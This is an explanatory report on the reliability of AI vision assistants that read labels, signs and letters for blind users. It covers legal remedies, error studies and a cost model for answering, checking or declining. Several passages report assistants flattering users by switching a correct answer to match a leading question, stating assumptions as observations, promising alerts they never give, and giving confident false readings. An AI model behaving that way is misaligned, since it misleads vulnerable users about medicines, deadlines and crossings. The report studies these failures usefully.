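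The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, set out the modern conditions for voiding a document that its signer misunderstood in *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970). Mrs Gallie, a widow of 78, had broken her glasses and signed a deed without reading it. She thought she was giving her house to her nephew, but the deed transferred it to his business associate, who then mortgaged it. She asked the courts to declare the deed void and lost. The defence is mainly for people who, through no fault of their own, cannot understand a document without help. They must prove that the document was radically different from what they believed they were signing, and that they took reasonable care. The judges kept the conditions strict because voiding a deed also harms innocent people, such as a lender who relied on the signature.

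No court appears to have decided whether a misreading by an AI assistant could meet these conditions. A blind signer clearly belongs to the group the defence protects. The older cases also help the signer, since they accept a misreading by a stranger and do not require that anyone lied. But a court might see an app as a tool the signer chose and operated, more like a faulty pair of glasses than a bystander who misreads a deed.

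Most claims would fail because the document must be radically different from what the signer believed it was. A lease with a higher rent than the assistant read out is still a lease, but a blind man who signs as a guarantor, believing that he is only a witness, has a much better argument.

Whether he took reasonable care is the hardest condition to predict. The other side would point to any warning in the app and argue that he could easily have asked a person. He could reply that blind people commonly use these tools, and that he should not have to show his finances to a neighbour. A court would probably expect more care over the sale of a house than over a gym membership. Care may matter less if no third party has relied on the document. In *Petelin v Cullen* (1975), a man who could not read English had signed an option to sell his land. Australia's High Court released him from it, and held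 that he did not have to disprove carelessness when no innocent third party was involved.

Other legal remedies are also limited. If a landlord's agent misread the lease aloud, the tenant could usually cancel it for misrepresentation, but a landlord who didn't know about the tenant's app has made no misrepresentation. Rules on correcting errors in electronic transactions may help with some online agreements, but they don't cover paper contracts. A sighted person who used an assistant to save time probably couldn't rely on *non est factum*, because they could have read the contract themselves.

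None of this would help Maria, because an eviction summons takes effect without her signature. She would have to persuade the court to reopen the case.

### Signs and live video

A sign's meaning depends on its position and direction as well as its words. An assistant can read "Platform 4" correctly and get the arrow wrong, or correctly describe a walk signal that belongs to a different crossing. Misreading a street name may mean a walk back, and misreading a bus number may mean an hour's delay, but a mistake about a pedestrian signal or a warning notice by an open trench could kill someone. Errors can also embarrass people. Alharbi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people accepted low-risk errors but not ones such as misreading the sign on a public toilet.

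Misread signs were also among the problems reported in a survey of 106 visually impaired people by Karamolegkou and colleagues, along with wrong directions and trouble with handwriting. The survey does not show how often these errors happen. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, VisionPal once identified flyers, notices and a map but could not read the text from a distance, though the user at least learned that there was something to walk up to.

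Live video should help with this, because the user can move closer and ask again without taking another photo. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested it with six blind people and two with low vision. They used the video mode OpenAI released in December 2024 to try nine everyday tasks, such as comparing juice cartons, finding a lift and finding a sheltered bench outdoors. Two researchers walked with them and stepped in when necessary.

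ChatGPT did well when the answer was clearly in view. It told one man to tilt a chocolate bar away from the light, and then it read the label. A woman with some sight followed its advice to head for the bright area and reached a building's entrance.

However, its directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her when there was none. It told another that the lift should be behind a wooden door, but when she asked, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. A user who hears that a lift is behind a door will naturally assume the assistant has seen a sign for it.

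ChatGPT also tended to agree with whatever the user suggested. One participant noticed that if she asked whether there were signs, it answered as though there were. It correctly identified two spray bottles she held up as ruby grapefruit, but when she asked whether they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and stated firmly that the label read peppermint citrus. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a reading, because the obvious check is to ask "Are you sure it's not the other one?" The same could happen if Maria asked whether the deadline in a letter was the 18th.

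Participants also asked ChatGPT to alert them when it saw a sign or an obstacle. It said it would, but stayed silent until they asked another question. One participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times. A user waiting for an alert can't tell whether there is no sign or the assistant has failed to mention it.

The app displayed a warning against using it for live navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety. But the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it, so the people who most needed it were the least likely to know about it. This could matter in a contract dispute if the other side argued that a blind signer had ignored the app's warnings.

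The study was small and exploratory. It did not measure an error rate for signs, and it tested a product that is now two years old. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, suggests that other models also fail to alert users unprompted. It used 47 hours of video, nearly all of it from visually impaired people, and scored models on whether they gave correct alerts at the right moment without being asked. On pedestrian lights, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.7 out of 100, GPT-4o 13.3 and GPT-5 8.7. On signs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.7, GPT-4o 38.3 and GPT-5 20.0.

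These scores combine timing with correctness, and a model that stayed silent would also lose points, so 28.7 does not mean that Gemini misread seven lights out of ten. The three models did much better when somebody asked them a question, scoring between 56.6 and 62.9, though those questions covered many subjects besides signs. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

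### Seconds at the kerb

Even a correct reading can come too late. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sighted by Default*, timed three assistants while nine visually impaired people used them to find places and objects. Be My AI, which works from single photographs, typically began its spoken reply 7.4 seconds after the user finished asking a question, and one reply in twenty took 13.9 seconds or more. Doubao, which works from live video, typically took 2.3 seconds, but its slowest replies took 7.6 seconds or more.

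A person walking at an ordinary pace of about 1.3 metres a second covers three metres in 2.3 seconds and nearly ten in 7.4 seconds, which is more than the width of many two-lane roads. Zhao and colleagues interviewed blind people, one of whom wanted obstacle warnings to be accurate "to half a second". Another said that "even a little bit of delay can be fatal".

A cautious user can wait and check a street name with a second photo or by asking a passer-by, but a pedestrian signal may change in the meantime. American guidelines generally call for a walk signal of at least seven seconds, so someone who asks Be My AI about the signal just as it appears may hear that it is safe to cross when it is already too late to start. The assistant has read the signal correctly, but the answer is out of date, and asking again causes another delay.

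A fast answer can still be wrong. Doubao was much faster than Be My AI, but only 64.5% of its directions matched the correct route. The system that Zhao and colleagues built typically took 2.8 seconds and was right 80.1% of the time. About one in five of its directions was still wrong, and a user at a crossing has no time to check which ones.

Maria has ten days, until 13 March, to phone the court, show the notice to a neighbour or photograph it again. That is enough time to check a date, though it is short for preparing a legal defence. At the kerb, the useful checks are those that don't depend on a reply from an assistant, such as listening for traffic or a beeping crossing signal.

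## How a photograph becomes a wrong answer

Errors can arise at several points between the camera and the spoken answer. The photo may not show the text clearly, or the app may shrink it and lose detail before sending it to the model. The model may mistake one character for another, or guess a likely word when it can't make out the real one. If the user then asks a follow-up question, the model may give a definite answer that nothing in the photo supports. These errors sound different to the listener, and some are much easier to notice than others.

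### The photo

A sighted person can see that a photo is bad and retake it, but a blind user has to hope that the app reports the problem. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, about two-thirds of those who answered the relevant question said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process.

Ordinary faults in a photo can make the text hard to read. A moving hand or a lens held too close blurs the letters. Poor framing cuts off part of the label, and a box lying on its side gives the model sideways text. Foil and glossy plastic reflect light, which can leave a white patch over some of the words. Bottles are hard to read even in a sharp photo, because the label curves away from the camera. Letters near the edge look squashed, and the rest of the sentence is round the back.

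Two older studies suggest that medicine labels used to be hard to read with a camera. According to Garg and colleagues, Davis and colleagues examined 265 photos of medicine packages that blind people had taken, from the VizWiz collection, and found only 46% legible. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that Granquist and colleagues tested Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading camera, and found that the tools read every word on printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

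The 13% figure describes software that newer models have largely replaced. The 46% figure is probably less outdated, because it describes the photos, and no model can read letters that a photo doesn't show. Phone cameras have improved since then, but users can still photograph the wrong side of the box.

### Four models and 1,859 photos

Garg and colleagues measured how much such faults affect vision-language models. They kept VizWiz photos that showed a single packaged product and that at least three of five sighted crowdworkers could describe. Further checks left 1,859 photos, 729 with no faults and 1,130 with at least one. They then asked four models to describe each product: GPT-4.1, which belongs to the same family as the models Be My AI and Seeing AI used at the time; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash; and Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, which anyone can download.

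Four researchers graded all 7,436 descriptions by hand, without knowing which model had written which. A description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety. Calling fried chicken "grilled chicken" counted as wrong, and so did leaving the flavour out of an otherwise accurate description. The failures include omissions as well as false statements. The table gives the share of correct descriptions.

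| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Two or more faults | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

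GPT-4.1 failed on about 1 in 66 clean photos and 1 in 4 flawed ones. Most of the flawed photos had more than one fault, so the rows for a single fault show the easier, less common cases.

Because faults tend to occur together, Garg and colleagues also used a statistical model called logistic regression to estimate how much each fault changes the odds of a correct description after accounting for the others. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Blur cut the odds by 88%, poor framing by 85% and rotation by 80%.

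Those percentages describe cuts in the odds of a right answer, and accuracy falls by less. For GPT-4.1 and a clean photo of a simple, flat label, the regression implies about 38 right answers for each wrong one, or 97% accuracy. Blur reduces this to about 4.5 for each wrong one, or 82%. That is still a serious loss, since the failure rate rises from about 3% to 18%.

The regression also shows that a second fault lowers accuracy less than the first. GPT-4.1's fitted accuracy on photos with both blur and poor framing is about 70%, whereas it would be about 41% if the two faults acted independently. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photo is bad enough, the model is error-prone whatever else is wrong with it. Fixing one fault may therefore not help much if another remains. A user who holds the phone steadier but still cuts off half the label will often get another wrong answer.

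Dense panels of text, such as nutrition tables, cut the odds by 44%, but curved labels, surprisingly, made no significant difference on their own. This seems to contradict the 13% from the older test, but the tasks were different. Granquist and colleagues counted words in the older test, while Garg and colleagues asked for the product's name, which is usually in large letters on the front. The instructions on a medicine bottle are in small letters and wrap around the side. One survey respondent complained that an app would not read all the instructions on eye drop bottles, which fits the older result better.

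The models also had different weaknesses. Rotation was the least harmful fault for GPT-4.1 and the most harmful for Molmo, so when a company changes the model behind its app, the app may start to misread kinds of photos it used to read correctly.

### What a bad photo sounds like

In the examples that Garg and colleagues publish, a bad photo often produced a detailed description of something else rather than a vague or hesitant answer. One blurred photo showed a can of light red kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified it correctly, but Gemini described a can of sliced strawberries in syrup, with a picture of strawberries on the label. Llama described tomato soup, and Molmo described turkey chilli. In another photo, poor framing had cut the brand name off a box of Sprite Zero. GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper, and the other three models answered Pepsi.

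Blur and rotation tend to make small print unreadable while leaving large print legible. The assistant can often still read a logo or brand name but not the flavour or the strength of a medicine, so it identifies the right product and gets the detail wrong.

A small difference that a blind user has no way to detect can determine whether a model identifies the product in a photo. In one photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, the label was blurred and sideways, and half of the "M" was out of the frame. All four models failed to identify it. Another photo was also blurred and sideways but included the whole "M", and three of the four models got it right.

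People reading medicine labels may do worse than 75%. The test left out photos that most crowdworkers couldn't describe, though users take many photos like that. The researchers could not reliably grade expiry dates or ingredient lists, which are usually in smaller print than the brand. The regression did not cover lighting faults such as glare because they were too rare in the sample. On the other hand, the prompt discouraged vague language, which may have led the models to guess. A more cautious prompt might have produced fewer false descriptions and more incomplete ones.

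### Fewer pixels

Many apps shrink a photo before the model processes it, because large images cost more and take longer. This can remove small print from a photo that was sharp when the user took it.

Suppose a phone photographs a medicine package on a table, and the photo is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 40 centimetres. Each millimetre gets ten pixels, so a decimal point a third of a millimetre wide gets about three. If the app shrinks the photo to 1,000 pixels wide, the decimal point gets less than one pixel and fades into the paper. A brand name in letters a centimetre high is still 25 pixels high, which is enough to read. The user hears the correct name of the medicine but a strength of 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg. Moving the camera closer would help, since the label would fill more of the picture, but nothing in the answer indicates that a closer photo is needed.

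Shrinking a photograph does little harm when the task depends on large print. *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications* (Bazzari and Bazzari, 2024) tested the model on 20 medicine packages. To imitate what ordinary people do, the researchers photographed the packages with a phone and sent the pictures through WhatsApp, which compresses them. The pictures ended up about 1,300 to 1,600 pixels across. GPT-4o recognised all 20 packages, as well as four that the researchers had blurred on purpose.

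That is a good result for July 2024, but it was an easy test of reading. Packages of well-known brands have large names and distinctive designs, and two of the four blurred ones had appeared in sharp photos earlier in the test. Bazzari and Bazzari graded GPT-4o's advice about each medicine. They did not ask it for an expiry date or for the dose on a pharmacist's label, where a lost decimal point would matter.

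The more recent *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 2,876 questions about pictures that people find easy. Some models received shrunken pictures and others the full-sized originals, though the test wasn't designed to compare the two. Qwen-3.8-Max, which received shrunken pictures, scored highest for reading text, so full resolution isn't enough to put a model ahead. Shrinking may still cause errors, because the test didn't compare the two sizes on the same model.

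### One wrong character

A model can misread a character even in a sharp, full-resolution photo. The clearest example comes from *Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images* (Sheikh, Dreesman and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, photographed 25 medicines as loose pills, front and back, on a grey background in good light from about 15 centimetres away, then asked ChatGPT-4, "What is this medication?" Most pills in the United States carry an imprint, a short code that identifies the medicine and its strength.

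ChatGPT named 22 of the 25 correctly. It got the other three wrong because it misread the imprint:

- It read "TEVA 2089" as "TEVA 2003", and so took a 50 mg tablet of hydrochlorothiazide, which lowers blood pressure, for the 25 mg version. A patient who needed 50 mg might then take two and get 100 mg.
- It read "660" as "550", and so took spironolactone, which doctors use for heart failure and high blood pressure, for a painkiller. The painkillers it named, naproxen and diclofenac, are ones that doctors usually tell people with kidney disease to avoid.
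- It read "NF 06" as "NF 05". In December 2023 this led it to identify a 90 mg tablet of nifedipine, another blood pressure medicine, as the diabetes medicine metformin. In August 2024 it identified the same tablet as nifedipine, but with a strength of 5 mg.

When the researchers typed in the correct imprints, ChatGPT identified all three medicines, which suggests that the main fault was in reading the imprints. ChatGPT was also unreliable at matching a code to a medicine. It read the same wrong code both times but named metformin first and nifedipine second.

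Sheikh and colleagues repeated the test over eight months with several versions of ChatGPT-4, and every version misread the three imprints in the same way. They count this consistency in ChatGPT-4's favour, but it makes the error harder for a patient to catch, because asking again, the obvious way to check a surprising answer, would have produced the same wrong code.

A wrong letter is often easier to catch than a wrong digit. If an assistant reads "metoprolol" as "metoprotol", someone who takes the drug regularly may notice that the name sounds odd. But if it reads 50 as 25, or 13 March as 18 March, nothing sounds wrong. The errors that matter most on a prescription or an official letter are mostly in the digits.

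### The likely word

Older OCR software worked mainly from the shapes of letters, and when it failed it often produced gibberish. A vision-language model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the image and on what usually comes next in text of that kind. When the image is unclear, the usual wording has more influence, so the answer reads well even if it doesn't match the label.

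Su and colleagues asked four models to extract the text from a picture, three times each. The picture contained the letters "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble, the kind that cartoonists use for shouting. All twelve answers were "Grito", Spanish for a shout, which is what a reader would expect to find there. Su and colleagues call this kind of error prior substitution, and they caution that their examples don't establish how often it happens or what causes it.

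The same tendency often helps. In one badly framed photo, only "Tid" and "DS" were visible from the words "Tide Pods", but GPT-4.1 and Gemini both identified the detergent correctly. In the test by Bazzari and Bazzari, the photos of four packages didn't show the active ingredient, but GPT-4o named it correctly each time from what it had learned in training, as a pharmacist would. But the user hears one continuous answer and can't tell which parts came from the package and which from the model's general knowledge.

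That distinction matters most when a label is unusual. Pharmacists label medicines partly to record how a patient's instructions differ from the standard ones. If a doctor has told someone to take half a tablet and the word "half" is blurred, the most likely sentence is "Take one tablet", which is also the one the patient is least likely to question.

Sometimes a model can give an answer that the image does not contain. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested seven models on 98 videos of household objects recorded by blind and low-vision people. They wrote 882 questions, including some about things the videos did not show. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon", although the video did not contain enough information to tell. The models scored between 56% and 78% on questions about the colour, shape or number of objects, but only between 8% and 18% on questions they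 should have declined to answer.

Telling the models to admit uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some improved only a little, while others began to decline questions they could have answered. These were the small, freely available models mentioned earlier, and stronger ones may handle the instruction better. But the result gives reason to doubt that a line such as "say so if you are not sure" in a developer's instructions is enough of a safeguard.

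Models also tend to choose the likely answer when they identify objects. When Karamolegkou and colleagues asked models to name things in videos, accuracy was 52% to 70% for everyday items and 21% to 44% for items made for blind people. One model mistook a liquid level indicator, which beeps when a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. Such equipment is rare in the pictures that models learn from, so blind people, who depend most on the assistant, own more of the things it is likely to get wrong.

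### When the user asks for more

In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which ran from October to December 2024, 20 people used an assistant called VisionPal in their own homes to ask their own questions. All of them had experience with such apps. The researchers asked them to use VisionPal about once a day, and the app sent daily reminders. After each use, participants could fill in a short survey about what they wanted to know and how far they trusted the answer. Three researchers then compared the app's statements with the photos.

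Of the 550 first descriptions that the researchers graded, 505 contained nothing false, 41 contained one false statement and four contained more than one. But each description was only one sentence, so it could be true and still leave out all of the small print.

The answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable. Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that 549 could be answered from the photo. The app's answers to 122 of those (22%) contained something false. Participants most often asked the app to read text or graphics, and 54 of those 156 answers (35%) contained something false. The following table separates these questions from the rest.

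| What the app did | Questions about text (156) | All other questions (393) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct answer, or an incomplete one with nothing false | 64 | 282 |
| Gave an answer containing something false | 54 | 68 |
| Declined to answer | 28 | 31 |
| Ignored the question or failed to reply | 10 | 12 |

The 35% understates the risk to someone who has just received an answer, because it includes the questions that VisionPal declined or ignored. When VisionPal answered questions about text, 54 of its 118 answers (46%) contained something false, compared with 19% for other questions.

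Most of the errors in reading text were small. The app gave wrong addresses, cooking times, numbers of servings and doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. It also made errors on photographs without text. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app answered that it had none, but a friend with him could see the mould.

When the app couldn't read text in a photo, it gave what Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe as "confident-sounding answers" instead of declining. It did decline some questions about text, but mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. The error rates leave out the 77 questions that the researchers judged unanswerable, in some cases because the photo was too blurred, so any false answers to those would add to the 122.

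Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that the follow-up answers went wrong so much more often than the descriptions because of how developers train these models. Training favours answers that people rate highly, and people tend to dislike being told "I am unsure". A model can therefore learn to give a plausible answer even when it can't read the label. This explanation is reasonable, but the study did not test it.

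They also cite research in which models became less reliable as conversations grew longer. That probably explains little here, since participants asked fewer than two questions per conversation on average. A simpler explanation is that the first description covers the large, obvious features, so people ask follow-up questions about the small print, which is hardest to read. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer, as it did when the woman asked about her ruby grapefruit spray and the assistant called it peppermint citrus.

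Good first descriptions may make later errors more dangerous. One participant gradually stopped checking the app's answers as accurate ones accumulated, although in this study the accuracy of the first descriptions clearly did not predict the accuracy of later answers.

The exact percentages come from one app, one model from August 2024 and 20 people, some of whom used the app far more than others. The developers gave the model no instructions on how to handle uncertainty, so a commercial product with better instructions might have done better even at the time. But the gap between describing an object and reading its label is so large that it probably wasn't limited to VisionPal.

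### How much newer models have changed

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in the two main studies, so it would be wrong to quote 75% (which was actually a success rate) or 22% as the error rate of a product on sale today. The best recent evidence on simple tasks is encouraging, with an important reservation.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people would find easy, some in text only and others with pictures. One question showed a neon sign and asked for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

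The questions came in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues asked each one repeatedly. Under a stricter score, which required a model to be right consistently across the repeats and variants, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They could answer at least one question in every group, so they had the necessary ability but did not use it every time. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text and symbols. Extra reasoning can correct an arithmetic slip, but it can do little if the model has misread the picture.

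*HumanSightBench*, also from November, reports much worse results. The best model overall, GPT-6-Astra, answered only 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three tries. On questions about reading text, the best score was 62.7%, and no model scored above 45.3% on the subset that tested recognising what a piece of text says. Before each question went into the test, three people had independently answered it correctly.

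The two results differ so much largely because the researchers chose their questions differently. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well, so their scores show that hard cases still exist, but not how often a user would meet one. Kelly and colleagues used a looser filter, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong at least once in four tries. Reading an ordinary, well-lit label is probably easier than either test.

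AI assistants may still misread labels in bad photos. Neither test consists of photos that blind people took, and Su and colleagues discarded low-quality images when they collected theirs, so the tests don't show how far accuracy on flawed photos has risen from 75%. It has very likely risen, because newer models are better at most visual tasks. But some of the old failures happened because detail was missing from the photo, and a better model can only make better guesses about that detail.

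Even a low error rate adds up for someone who relies on an assistant every day. If a user asked for ten readings a day and 97% of them were right, they would hear a wrong one about every three days. Some of those errors would appear on one try and not the next, like the ones in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a second try might expose them. Others would repeat, as when ChatGPT misread the "NF 06" on the nifedipine tablet as "NF 05" in every test over eight months.

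## Deciding which requests need extra checks

Designers need to decide which requests require confirmation based on how likely a wrong answer is and how much harm it could do. Making users confirm every reading, even the flavour of a soup, would stop some errors, but most users would probably start approving everything without listening.

### Four questions about a request

A designer can sort requests by asking four questions:

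1. What is the worst misreading that could realistically happen, and what would the user do because of it?
2. Could the user undo the result?
3. How long would the user have to correct the mistake before it did harm?
4. Would anything besides the assistant reveal the mistake in that time?

If the worst realistic misreading is only a nuisance, the assistant can answer without an extra check. If it could cause serious harm, and the user couldn't undo it or probably wouldn't notice in time, the request is high-stakes and needs an extra check. If the harm could come before anyone finished a check, the assistant should decline. The table applies these rules to eight requests.

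| Request | Harm from a misreading | Can the user undo it? | Time to correct it | Would the user notice? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup tin, no allergies | Wrong lunch | Yes | Minutes | Yes, by smell or taste | Answer |
| Allergen list | Allergic reaction | Not after eating | Until the first bite | Rarely | Check |
| Pill bottle | Wrong medicine or dose | Not after swallowing | Until the next dose | Only if the tablets are familiar | Check |
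| Insulin pen | Dangerously low blood sugar | Not after injecting | Until the injection | Only if the pens feel different | Check |
| Utility bill | Overpayment or late fee | Usually | Weeks | Often, from earlier bills | Answer |
| Court letter | Losing a case by default | Rarely | Days or weeks | Rarely | Check |
| Contract to sign | Unwanted obligations | Rarely | Until signing | Rarely | Check |
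| Crossing signal | Injury or death | No | Seconds | Sometimes, from the traffic | Decline |

A bill and a court letter both contain a date and an amount, but a mistake in reading the court letter is harder to undo, because a court rarely reopens a case, while a company will usually refund an overpayment.

A simpler product might skip these questions and treat every picture of a medicine as high-stakes, but that category is too coarse. Suppose a man asks which jar on the shelf contains his vitamins. If the assistant points him to the jam, he feels the wrong lid and tries again. He then asks how many milligrams of warfarin are in each tablet, and a misplaced decimal point could put him in hospital. Both questions concern medicines, and he might even ask them about the same photo, but only the second clearly needs a check. (The first would need one too if the warfarin came in a jar like the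 vitamin jar.)

The designer should therefore sort requests by the detail the user will act on and by what is known about the user. One person may ask about a list of ingredients out of curiosity, but a user with a severe allergy could die if the assistant misreads it.

Blind users already do some of this sorting. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI in a laboratory and then for ten days in their daily lives. Some trusted it with food, clothes or cars but turned to a sighted person for medicines. For medicine labels, test dates and medical reports, participants preferred to ask a person or compare several AI tools. But nearly half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed would mostly rely on AI alone for such tasks, so designers can't assume users will always be this careful.

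### The cost of answering, checking and declining

The four questions identify the serious requests, but they don't determine how likely an error must be before a check is worth its cost. A simple calculation can do this. It uses five quantities:

- *e* is the probability that the reading is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if the user accepts a wrong reading.
- *c* is the cost of a check.
- *d* is the check's catch rate, the share of wrong readings that it stops.
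- *r* is the cost to the user of getting no answer.

Answering at once causes the user an average loss of *eL*. Checking first causes an average loss of *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the user always bears the burden of the check, *c*, and still suffers from the errors it misses. Declining causes a loss of *r*.

Checking is cheaper than answering when *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L* is less than *eL*. This simplifies to *c* < *edL*, so a check pays once

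*e* > *c* / (*dL*).

Declining is cheaper than checking when *r* is less than *c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*, or

*e* > (*r* − *c*) / ((1 − *d*)*L*).

Suppose a wrong reading is as bad for the user as losing 1,000 minutes, a check takes one minute and stops half of all errors, and finding someone else to read the label takes 20 minutes. The assistant should then check if the chance of an error is above 1/500, or 0.2%, and decline to read the label if it is above 19/500, or 3.8%.

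| Chance of an error | Cost of answering | Cost of checking | Cost of declining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.5 | 20 | Answer |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | Check |
| 3% | 30 | 16 | 20 | Check |
| 10% | 100 | 51 | 20 | Decline |

For the soup, a wrong reading might waste only five minutes. A check would then save time on average only if the chance of an error exceeded 40%. Declining would never save time, because even a certain error would waste less time than finding another reader. At any error rate that people would tolerate in a product, the assistant should answer without checking.

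A thousand minutes is about 17 hours, which understates the harm of a serious overdose. If we count the overdose as 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks, the assistant should decline once the chance of an error exceeds 0.038%, roughly one reading in 2,600. Few assistants are likely to be that reliable with real photos of medicine labels. A check that stopped 99% of errors instead of half would raise the limit to 1.9%, so a better check can allow the assistant to answer some of the most dangerous requests it would otherwise have to decline.

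The designer should also include in *c* the time wasted when a check rejects a correct reading. The loss is an average over all wrong readings, many of which would do no harm even if the user believed them.

### A check that catches nothing

As the catch rate *d* falls towards zero, the total cost of checking approaches *c* + *eL*, which is the cost of the check itself plus the full expected loss. The check stops being worthwhile before *d* reaches zero. Comparing the two thresholds shows that checking is the cheapest option at some error rate only if *d* is greater than *c*/*r*, which is 5% in the example. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so a check that catches almost no errors isn't worth running even for a very dangerous request.

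Asking the user to confirm a reading doesn't help if she has nothing to compare it with. Suppose the assistant reads "5 milligrams" on a new box of tablets and asks a blind woman whether that is right. She might catch an error if she knows her prescription, but otherwise she can only say yes or give up. The question then takes a minute and catches no errors, though it may make her feel that the reading has been checked. Without a better check, the assistant should answer if the chance of an error is below *r*/*L*, which is 2% in the example, and otherwise decline.

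The share of errors caught depends on the person as well as the product. The same question might catch most errors about a medicine someone has taken for ten years, but none about one they collected this morning.

### Chow's reject option and Horvitz's assistant

The choice between answering and declining is an old problem in pattern recognition. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) traces the standard solution to a 1970 paper by Chow, who gave a classifier a "reject option". The classifier should decline when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining (*eL* > *r* in the notation above). Chow treated all errors as equally bad, and later researchers extended the rule to errors that differ in severity.

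Chow also assumed that an error is worse than a rejection, and a rejection worse than a correct answer, as Hu (2011) explains in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* This assumption fails for the soup, because getting no answer is worse than getting the wrong soup.

The penalty for refusing to answer is hard to set. Hu points out that an application may suggest how bad its errors are, but the penalty for a refusal is generally unknown, which makes the rule subjective. It is also hard to express internal bleeding and a 20-minute wait in the same units. A designer can avoid setting the penalty directly by choosing a target, such as at most one wrong dose per 1,000 answers, and having the system answer as many requests as the target allows. Franc and colleagues proved that this leads to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, in which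 the system refuses when the expected loss exceeds some cut-off. Choosing the target is still a value judgement, because a stricter target implies that refusals matter less.

Chow's rule has no option to check. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a program with a similar option, LookOut, which looked for meetings mentioned in e-mails. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead. It chose the option with the highest expected value, based on a value assigned to each possible outcome. This produced two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

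These thresholds changed with the situation. An unwanted calendar window was worse for someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut required a higher probability that the user wanted one before opening it. Similarly, a check by a vision assistant is more disruptive when the user is holding a hot pan or standing at the front of a queue.

LookOut's dialogue dealt with uncertainty about what the user wanted. The user knew the answer, so asking could resolve it almost every time. When the uncertainty is about what a label says, as with a vision assistant, asking the user helps only as far as the user already knows. A designer who copies LookOut's dialogue without noticing this difference may overestimate how many errors it will stop.

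Horvitz also recommended giving a less precise service when the system was uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A vision assistant could likewise read out the name of a medicine and report that the strength is illegible. This is often better than guessing the strength or refusing to read the box.

### The confidence problem

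The calculation requires an estimate of *e* for the particular reading. Asking the model how confident it is gives a usable estimate only if its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Vision-language models have mostly been poorly calibrated when tested.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two small models to identify the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four names for each. Ferdous then repeated the test with the photos digitally blurred, darkened, tilted or otherwise degraded. One model, Qwen2-VL, was right 99% of the time on clean photos and 22% of the time on very dark ones, about what guessing would achieve. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout.

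Suppose a wrong reading loses the user 100 minutes and the other time losses are as before. The assistant should then check when the chance of an error exceeds 2% and decline when it exceeds 38%. The true chance was 1% on clean photos, so it should answer those, and 78% on very dark ones, so it should decline those. But its stated confidence implies a chance of 10% to 13% for both, so it would check every photo, wasting the user's time on the clean ones and attempting very dark ones it should decline.

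Ferdous also examined a signal that users never hear, the average probability the model assigned to each piece of text in its answer. Researchers score such signals by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence typically scored about 50%, while its internal probabilities scored over 90% in most conditions. In very dark photos, where users most need the signal, the internal probabilities scored only 62%, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

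These were small models doing a multiple-choice task, and many conditions produced only a few wrong answers, so the scores are rough. Larger models may do better. Small models still matter because they can run on a phone, and companies that build on someone else's closed model may have no access to its internal probabilities. Ferdous cites a 2025 study in which Borszukovszki and colleagues tested three older commercial models, including GPT-4 Vision, and found that they remained overconfident as the images got worse.

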